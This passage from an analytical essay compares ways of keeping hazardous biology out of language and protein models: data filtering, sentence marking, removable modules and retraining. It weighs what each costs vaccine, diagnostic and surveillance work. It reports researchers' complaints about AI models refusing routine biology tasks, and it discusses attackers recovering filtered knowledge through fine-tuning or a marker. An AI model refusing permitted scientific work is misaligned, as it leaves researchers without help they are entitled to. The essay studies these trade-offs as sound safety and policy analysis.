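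The gap was also wide in the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the model trained with token replacement did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The model trained with document filtering did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Scores on two medical exams were around chance with either method. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU's biology questions and had no visible effect on other subjects, but MMLU has too few biology questions to reveal a modest loss.

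Larger models also seem to cope better with aggressive filtering. In a separate series of models with up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they masked. As the models grew, the aggressively filtered ones came closer to predicting medical text poorly and non-medical text well. They suggest that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the benign text, and a larger model learns more from what is left. At any given size, however, heavier filtering made the models worse at predicting every kind of text. A developer could recover some benign knowledge by using a larger model, but the experiment doesn't show that the loss disappears, and 521 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

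Token filtering is best at saving unrelated text that shares a document with flagged text. A medical textbook, for example, would lose passages from its chapter on infectious disease but keep the rest. Token filtering can save harmless biomedical text only if the labels distinguish it from the content the filter is meant to remove. Nearly every sentence in the hepatitis B abstract uses the vocabulary of virology, so a token classifier with the same broad labels would hide most of it.

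### Does token filtering always spare more biology?

Rathi and Radford call token filtering a "Pareto improvement" over document filtering, meaning that it removes as much of the targeted knowledge while losing less benign knowledge. In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi ran both methods on the same corpus with nearly the same definition of medicine. They measured loss on the correct answers to 454 MMLU biology questions and four sets of medical questions. The table gives the rise in loss over an unfiltered model, and the biology rise as a share of the medical one.

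| Parameters | Document filter: biology | Document filter: medicine | Ratio | Token filter: biology | Token filter: medicine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.49 | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 2.39 | 0.33 |
| 224 million | 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 2.47 | 0.25 |
| 521 million | 0.40 | 1.37 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 2.61 | 0.28 |
| 1,030 million | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.35 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.33 |

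If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of $\Delta$ multiplies the typical probability of each token in a correct answer by

$$e^{-\Delta}$$

In the largest model, document filtering reduced that probability to 64% of its former value for biology and 28% for medicine. Token filtering reduced it to 36% for biology and 5% for medicine.

Token filtering removed far more medicine but also did about twice as much damage to biology, and the ratios are almost the same at every size. If the damage from document filtering grew in proportion to the medicine removed, a document filter strict enough to raise medical loss by 3.04 would raise biology loss by about 1.05, compared with 1.01 for token filtering. With 454 biology questions and one pretraining run per model, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

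These results don't refute Rathi and Radford's claim, because a fair test would compare the two filters at equal medical loss. Damage to biology may not grow in proportion to medical loss. To remove more medicine, a document filter has to remove documents that are less and less medical, so the damage could rise steeply.

The two filters also used classifiers based on different labels and language models, though each covered 20% of the corpus's tokens in the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi set the token filter's strength to match the general loss of a third method. General loss was 0.06 higher than the unfiltered model's with token filtering and 0.02 lower with document filtering. One likely reason is that other documents replace those dropped by a document filter, whereas the model learns nothing from the tokens that a token filter hides. The token filter was also quite aggressive, since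 its F1 score peaked when it hid only 9.2% of tokens.

The document filter was imprecise by design. Its cut-off caught 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. Many of the others were probably about biology, since the classifier ranked documents by how closely they resembled medical text. Removing those biology documents would explain much of the spillover.

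The size of the spillover depends heavily on the test. In the 113-million-parameter models, document filtering raised loss on running text 1.3 to 1.4 times as much for bioRxiv (the benign field) as for PubMed (the target). This may be partly because the bioRxiv texts were abstracts, which are dense with specialist terms. The ratio of about one third comes from exam-style questions and may not hold for reading or writing biology.

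Glarou and Jaggi were most interested in the third method, which they call suppression. It starts with document filtering and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical of the removed documents. In the largest model, this raised medical loss by 4.09 and biology loss by 0.59, a ratio of 0.14. Compared with document filtering alone, adding suppression raised medical loss a lot and biology loss only a little. However, it can't bring back the benign text that the filter dropped, and about 6% of the documents it trains against aren't medical. Mislabelling those documents does more harm than it would in ordinary filtering, because the model learns to predict them badly.

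### Marking hazardous sentences

A developer could also leave all the text in the corpus and teach the model when not to use it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put a special marker before hazardous sentences and trained the model to treat the marker as a switch. They applied this method, called Token Inoculation, to finished models instead of training new ones from scratch.

The researchers first scored sentences from the WMDP forget collection. They wrote one list of keywords for laboratory manipulation, such as "plasmid" and "gain-of-function", and another for clinical work, such as "patient" and "cohort". A sentence scored higher the more its overall wording resembled sentences that matched the first list. At their chosen threshold, 40.5% of the sentences received the marker. The researchers then trained the model on the marked documents and Wikipedia text.

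In the second step, the model was trained on 2,000 questions from the same collection to give the hazardous answer when the marker was present, and to refuse a sample of the same questions when it was absent. The public uses the model without the marker, which only the company running the model can insert.

This lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, from 79.2% to 17.9%. The model's average score on MMLU's biology, virology and non-STEM questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training, without the hazardous answers, lowered that average to 47.9%.

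Most of the questions in the average have nothing to do with biology, so it hides the damage that matters here. In a separate test in chat format, Lee and colleagues report each subject on its own:

| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | Marker absent | Marker supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 79.2% | 10.1% | 80.4% |
| MMLU biology | 89.6% | 66.4% | 84.9% |
| MMLU virology | 53.6% | 45.2% | 53.6% |

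Without the marker, the model lost 23 points on benign biology, where it refused a fifth of the questions, and 8 points on virology, where it refused a quarter. A student asking those questions would notice the loss at least as much as with a filtered model. But the knowledge is still in the model, so when the company supplies the marker, the virology score returns to its original level and the biology score comes within 5 points of where it started.

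Marking can therefore repair every kind of benign loss for a trusted user, including that of dual-use text. It does much less for everyone else. It also requires the company to keep the model on its own servers, because anyone who could download the weights could insert the marker. Lee and colleagues compared marking with refusal training and unlearning but not with filtered pretraining, so it's unclear whether marking or filtering withholds more biology from the public.

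They also found a moderate correlation (0.54 across 24 training runs) between how much hazardous knowledge a model had kept and how well it refused only the hazardous questions. Rathi and Radford's results partly support this. After they trained their models to refuse health questions, the model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model with token replacement didn't, so missing knowledge doesn't always make refusals imprecise. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model that has never read virology could probably learn to refuse the whole subject, but it would struggle to refuse only the dangerous part.

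### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach lets the model learn from the hazardous text but controls where it stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a model's parameters for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only those parameters, which the researchers could later remove. On Wikipedia, this gave a better trade-off between removing knowledge of biology and keeping other knowledge than either their weaker or their stricter filter.

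The method also tolerates missing labels. Biology articles that the classifier missed still mostly updated the reserved parameters, apparently because those parameters were already the best at predicting such text. Developers often set a low threshold for fear of missing something, which catches more benign text. If the model sorts some of the missed text by itself, they can use a narrower label and leave neighbouring fields alone.

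*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of the model has a large shared part and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. Ordinary text trains the shared part. A virology paper always trains the virology module and, with a set probability (one half in the main experiment), also trains the shared part. During some of the ordinary training, a randomly chosen module is also active, so the shared part learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off for each user.

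The clearest figures come from a small test on children's stories, in which four of 48 story topics stood in for restricted subjects. Roland and colleagues express each result as the share of compute at which ordinary training would reach the same loss. On the unrestricted topics, the modular model scored 0.94, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. Its performance on benign text therefore fell by the equivalent of losing about 6% of the training compute, only slightly more than with filtering. On restricted topics whose modules were switched on, it scored 0.95. In a separate test, the team raised the number of restricted topics from four to 20 without changing the total amount of restricted text. The score on ordinary stories stayed at about 0.88, so dividing the restricted text more finely seems to do little harm to performance on ordinary text.

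The team also trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. It performed nearly as well on ordinary text as a model without modules, and about as well as filtering at both removing and keeping the restricted subjects. The drop in performance on ordinary text stayed small across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But that measure averages over web pages, code and papers from many fields, so a drop confined to immunology would hardly change it.

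For a trusted user, switching on the virology module restores what the model learned from both harmless and dual-use biomedical text. For everyone else, the loss depends on what went into the module. The virology module was trained on biomedical papers chosen by subject, so a paper on hepatitis treatment would be included along with one on making a virus more transmissible. Half of the virology training also updates the shared part of the model, so some of the harmless knowledge may still reach the public version, but so may some of the hazardous knowledge.

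### Training the removed text back in

The simplest way to serve trusted users may be to filter strictly, release the resulting model to the public, and train a second copy on the removed text. Rathi and Radford suggest this for dual-use knowledge and expect it to be fairly cheap for a developer, but their evidence is indirect. Filtering was about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning. This shows that a model retains much of what it learns early in training, but the second copy would be trained on the removed text last.

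Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that a little retraining isn't enough to restore the knowledge lost to filtering. They trained their filtered models on PubMed articles, as an attacker might, until the models predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. With document filtering, the 521-million-parameter model needed only about 120,000 tokens, perhaps twenty full papers. But it had learned to imitate the style of medical papers without recovering the medical knowledge. Its loss on medical questions rose from 1.37 to 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, and its loss on biology questions rose from 0.42 to 0.66 above.

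A developer would use far more text than this, and could mix in ordinary text to protect what the model already knows. Roland and colleagues tested a version of this approach by training a small add-on for each restricted subject on top of a filtered model. The add-ons recovered the restricted subjects about as well as the built-in modules did. But there were only about 40 million tokens of restricted text per subject, and the researchers note that such add-ons may be too small to absorb knowledge on the scale of pretraining.

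Retraining can restore any text the developer has kept, including unrelated text that the filter removed by mistake. But a basketball report or an abstract on liver disease belongs in the public model, not in one reserved for trusted users, and restoring it there requires better labels. For dual-use text, retraining means that the developer judges users instead of documents, and users must prove a legitimate need. Supplying papers when a user asks a question would avoid retraining, but the developer would still have to decide who gets access.

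### Who decides what to label

All these methods begin with a label, and applying labels more precisely can't correct one that is too broad. The keyword scores in Token Inoculation show how easily a label can be too broad. Lee and colleagues print a marked document about inherited immune disorders and the Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever. Seven of its 18 sentences carry the hazard marker. At least two of those seven give an attacker no obvious help: one lists the types of immune cell that control the infection, and another explains that finding certain mutations helps researchers identify proteins involved in the immune response.

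The best threshold also depended on how the researchers tested the model. Marking 40.5% of the sentences gave the best balance on multiple-choice questions, while marking about 64.5% was best when the model had to write its own answers. In both cases, the best threshold roughly matched the hazard scores of the training questions, which the researchers had selected using the same keywords. This shows that the marking should agree with the training questions, but not which virology should be available to the public.

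Rathi and Radford acknowledge that dual-use text is hard to filter correctly. Their token classifier could learn almost as well from labels on whole documents as from labels on single tokens, so a biosecurity team might not need to annotate text word by word. The team would still have to decide whether to label a gene-therapy paper on adenovirus vectors, which are on Lee and colleagues' list of hazardous keywords, as target content or as medicine.

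## Whether the loss falls on work that protects against disease and attack

Several COVID-19 vaccines use adenovirus vectors to carry a viral gene into human cells, so a filter that labels text on these vectors as hazardous would remove some vaccine research. A critic of filtering could generalise from this case and argue that hazard filters weaken the people who defend against outbreaks and biological attacks. The argument has four steps:

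1. Work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, diagnostic tests and disease surveillance uses the vocabulary of pathogens.
2. Hazard filters select text by that vocabulary, or by its resemblance to papers that use it.
3. Models learn less about subjects whose text developers have removed.
4. People who do defensive work rely on those models.

### How much of the argument has evidence

The claims about vocabulary are the best supported. A paper about a vaccine has to name the virus that the vaccine protects against, and the published sample of blocklist terms includes several from diagnostics and surveillance. But nobody has published the share of vaccine or diagnostic text that a hazard filter removes.

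Models learn less about a subject when a filter removes most of the text on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford asked their largest models health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The models trained with token filtering did ten times worse than the unfiltered model on correctness and four times worse on relevance and coherence. Document filtering had a milder effect. The filters in that experiment targeted medicine, so a weapons filter should do less damage in fields that lose only part of their text. How much less is unknown, because the usual benchmarks have too few questions on these fields.

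There is less evidence that defenders rely on language models. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that frontier AI should give an advantage to people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. This suggests that OpenAI expects demand, but it sells the product and has an interest in saying so. Its argument isn't evidence that a vaccine laboratory would work more slowly with a filtered model.

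Even if all four steps hold, they show only that defenders lose something. Attackers lose from the same filter, and which side loses more depends partly on who has alternatives. A vaccine laboratory can ask its virologists, while an untrained attacker probably depends more on a model's explanations. But defenders are far more numerous, so a small loss for each of them could add up. Nobody has measured the loss to either side.

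### Giving the model the missing paper

Defenders could make up for knowledge a filtered model lacks by putting the relevant text in the prompt. This worked in the 1,000-question test by O'Brien and colleagues, where filtered models did well when given the right abstract. The team had asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

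This is a useful result, because a model that had read little virology might have been unable to follow the abstracts at all. But the questions are so easy that the test mostly measures whether a model can find an answer in a paragraph. It doesn't measure whether the model can combine several papers, judge whether a study is sound, or realise that it needs a different paper.

Defensive work often begins before anyone knows which papers to look up. A public-health analyst with a cluster of unexplained fevers has to think of possible causes before searching for any of them. A search tool helps, but a filtered model may choose poor queries. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, a much coarser distinction than an analyst would need.

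Tasks that need many background facts are also more exposed to failed searches. Suppose a task needs $m$ facts, the model already knows $k$ of them, and a search finds each of the others with probability $q$. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of having every fact is

$$q^{\,m-k}$$

If a task requires ten facts and each search succeeds 95% of the time, a model that already knows eight has a 90% chance of getting them all, and a model that knows none has a 60% chance. If each search succeeds 99% of the time, the chances are 98% and 90%, so better search would close much of the gap. The calculation also overstates the advantage of knowing the facts, since models misremember them and a careful scientist would check the source anyway.

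O'Brien and colleagues note that if an attacker can search for harmful information, the model probably adds little, because the attacker could use the search tool without it. The same reasoning applies to defenders. A virologist who has already found the abstract that answers a question needs the model for little more than faster reading.

Other safeguards can take away the retrieval option. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts. They present this as a strength because it closes a gap that filtering leaves open to attackers. On a model that anyone can download, it would close that gap to defenders too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users.

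Retrieval also works less well for people without a university library. Abstracts are free online, but many full papers, with the methods and results a researcher would need, require a subscription. A model trained on the literature can partly replace a library for a student or a doctor at a small clinic, so they probably lose more from filtering than a virologist at a large institute does.

### Access for vetted users

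Developers could instead offer a more capable model to people they have vetted. OpenAI already does this with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. When it launched in April 2026, only qualified customers in the United States could use it (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). According to an update in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

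A second programme, Rosalind Biodefense, is aimed at defenders. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI pays the access costs of selected developers who build tools for early warning, diagnostics and vaccine development. OpenAI also offers federal agencies early access (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*).

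Vetted access can fill gaps in background knowledge better than retrieval can, but only if the model was trained on the removed text. A model that refuses fewer questions but was trained on the same filtered data would have the same gaps. The developer would need to train a separate model, retrain a filtered one on the removed text, or keep the knowledge in parts of the model that it could switch on for vetted users.

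Vetting also excludes some researchers. A programme for eligible organisations may not accept independent researchers, and a small laboratory may lack the staff to apply. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months to consider a request, that scientists have complained some decisions seem arbitrary, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. These committees control access to data, not AI models, but a team responding to an outbreak could hardly wait months for either.

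### Refusals are a different loss

Some researchers say AI safeguards already get in their way, but their complaints concern refusals, which happen when someone uses a model and it declines to answer or a separate classifier blocks the exchange. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher who ran into such safeguards asks what happens when they restrict work meant to prevent disease. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, a user describes more than a year of unpredictable refusals of routine biology tasks. The user adds that the burden is heavier for scientists in Brazil and other countries where access to software, reagents and institutional resources is already unequal.

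Developers know about this loss. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that a model that refuses whenever it is in doubt could affect clinicians, frustrate students and hinder beneficial research. A safety leader at Anthropic says the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

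These accounts support the claim that some life scientists want to use language models, but they are not evidence of harm from filtered training data. A company can lift a refusal for one user, but it can't restore text that was left out of training by changing that user's settings. Users also notice refusals, while a gap in a model's knowledge is more likely to produce a fluent answer that is vague or wrong, which gives them no reason to suspect a filter. The lack of complaints about filtering is therefore weak evidence that it does no harm.

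A user can partly distinguish a refusal from missing knowledge by pasting the relevant paper into the prompt. If the model still declines, the problem is a refusal. If it now answers well, it probably lacked the knowledge, though the cause could be the model's size or chance gaps in its training data rather than a filter. Refusals did not complicate the main comparisons by O'Brien and colleagues, which used models without refusal training.

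### Genome and protein models

Filters for genome and protein models have exactly defined targets, so when a developer excludes a group of viruses, researchers can see which tasks the model performs worse on.

The training data of the genome model Evo 2 includes phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, but excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). The protein model ESM3-open was trained without many viral proteins. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that both models did poorly on some tasks involving viruses. They add that when some of them trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, it became better at predicting which SARS-CoV-2 variants escape immunity. Health agencies want such predictions when they decide whether to update a vaccine, so the exclusion probably deprived defenders of something useful,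 though an attacker could want the same predictions.

Neither result shows how much Evo 2 lost, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for protein models in October 2026. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. The full training set held 49.5 million proteins, and the four filters removed these numbers:

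| Proteins removed | Number | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| From virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| From virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| From all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The widest filter removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, 82% of all the proteins it removed. The models' average loss (their error in predicting hidden parts of a protein) on non-viral proteins still changed by no more than 0.006 at any model size. Removing many non-viral proteins therefore doesn't always do measurable harm, but an average over 3,000 varied proteins could hide worse predictions for those most like viral ones.

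Performance on viral proteins fell, and it fell more in larger models. Removing all viral proteins from the training data raised the largest model's loss on them by 0.173. Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations, compared with laboratory measurements. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. The largest model's average score fell by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements and hardly changed across 186 non-viral ones.

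Most of the damage fell on viruses that governments don't list as biosecurity threats. The next table gives the rise in loss for the 650-million-parameter model after all viral proteins were removed. "Listed" viruses are on an export-control or US select-agent list, except for a few that the researchers added by hand.

| Test proteins | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Phages and unclassified viruses | 0.029 |
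| Viruses that infect other eukaryotes but not humans | 0.027 |
| Human viruses that are not listed | 0.361 |
| Listed human viruses, except influenza A | 0.070 |
| Influenza A | 0.008 |

Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for most of this pattern. In the largest model, the mutation score fell by 0.342 across six sets of retrovirus measurements, but by only 0.018 across nine sets from the influenza family. An HIV researcher would therefore lose much more from this filter than someone working on influenza, whether for defense or attack.

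Filtering hurt predictions for retroviruses most. Maiwald and colleagues suggest this is partly because the unfiltered models predicted them best. Filtering can't remove an ability the model would never have learned, and models of this type are generally weak on viral proteins. A stronger model might therefore lose more on influenza. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences may be noise.

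Phage research is the clearest case of benign viral work, since doctors sometimes use phages against resistant bacteria. The table shows a small loss for phage proteins, and mutation scores for one phage family fell by only 0.010 across five sets of measurements. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the removed families restored most of the lost performance. This helps defenders who hold the data but also weakens the safeguard.

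The comparison with text filters is loose. Facts about HIV appear in clinic leaflets, news reports and textbooks as well as virology papers, so a language model has more chances to learn them from text that a filter keeps. But the protein results are good evidence that a filter can do most of its damage outside the group of pathogens that motivated it.

### Restricting only narrow classes of data

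If broad exclusions hurt defenders, narrower ones might hurt them less. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created pathogen data. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and would carry no restrictions. Level 1 covers sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes, and providers would log who uses them. The levels rise from there to measurements of what makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. For the top two levels, approved researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure system, and only checked results could leave.

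The proposal doesn't apply to existing data, so it wouldn't change what a text filter removes from the web today. But it shows how hard it is to restrict hazardous knowledge without also restricting defensive work. Level 2 includes data on how diagnostic tests perform against normal and altered viruses, and Level 4 includes measurements of how strongly antibodies bind to viruses with pandemic potential. People who design tests and vaccines produce and use both kinds of data.

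Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit the burden on these researchers. They call for guaranteed response times, appeals to a neutral arbiter, and public money for a shared secure system that small laboratories could use. They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That exemption would help vaccine developers during an outbreak, but surveillance is often most valuable before anyone has recognised the outbreak.

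Sources disagree about whether any narrow exclusion can work. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that developers can't identify in advance which specific data to remove to block risky predictions, such as increased virulence, while still allowing related beneficial ones, such as whether a viral-vector vaccine is harmless. On this view, the main option is to exclude large amounts of data.

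The results of Maiwald and colleagues only partly conflict with the National Academies' objection. In their 650-million-parameter models, the narrowest filter removed about 2% as many proteins as the widest but raised viral loss 63% as much. It also had little effect on most virus families left in the data. A developer can therefore target particular viruses. But the objection also covers different uses of knowledge about the same virus, and excluding a whole family removes the defensive uses along with the offensive ones.

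Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's lead authors, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance identifies which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers make their "best guess" and exclude viral data voluntarily. She also says legitimate researchers should have access. Similar guidance for text could, for example, distinguish experiments that make a virus more transmissible from reports of vaccine trials. A blocklist of virology terms treats both alike.

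### A test on defensive tasks

A controlled experiment could settle much of the argument by comparing at least two language models with the same design, training length and later tuning, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Random text from the rest of the corpus should replace what the filter removed, because replacing it with other biology text would hide part of the loss.

Both models would then attempt tasks from several fields, including vaccines, antivirals, diagnostics and surveillance. Cardiology would serve as a comparison because it is far from the filter's target. Practitioners should write the tasks, and biosecurity specialists should check that they are safe. Some tasks should require fluent background knowledge. Examples include proposing causes for an unusual cluster of illness, finding a flaw in a vaccine trial, or working out why a diagnostic test gave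 a false result. The researchers would count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Each model would attempt comparable tasks under four conditions:

| Condition | What a loss from filtering would indicate |
|---|---|
| No documents | Missing background knowledge |
| Search of free sources | A loss for users without subscriptions |
| Search that includes subscription journals | A loss that a good library doesn't repair |
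| The relevant paper in the prompt | Trouble understanding the paper, not finding it |

For a field $s$ and condition $c$, the loss is the unfiltered model's score minus the filtered model's:

$$L_{s,c}=U_{s,c}-F_{s,c}$$

If filtering hurts defensive work more than other work, a filtered model should lose more on vaccine or diagnostic tasks than on cardiology tasks. If the losses are equal when the model has no documents to consult, the claim is wrong for that filter and those tasks. If vaccine scores fall ten points without documents but only one point when the model can search free sources, retrieval recovers 90% of the loss, even for people without library access. If most of the loss remains when the model is given the right paper, defenders would need a model trained on the removed text.

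If exactly one of the two models succeeds on a quarter of the tasks, the test would need about 800 tasks in a field to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss there. To detect a five-point difference between the losses in two fields, it would need about 1,600 tasks in each. The researchers would also need several training runs per filter to distinguish the loss from random variation between runs.

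A version that needs less compute could start every run from the same pretrained model and filter only the annealing text. With the O'Brien team's split between pretraining and annealing, each extra run would take roughly an eleventh of the compute needed to train from the beginning. This version would miss any loss from filtering the pretraining text, but it would cover the stage with most of the specialist papers.
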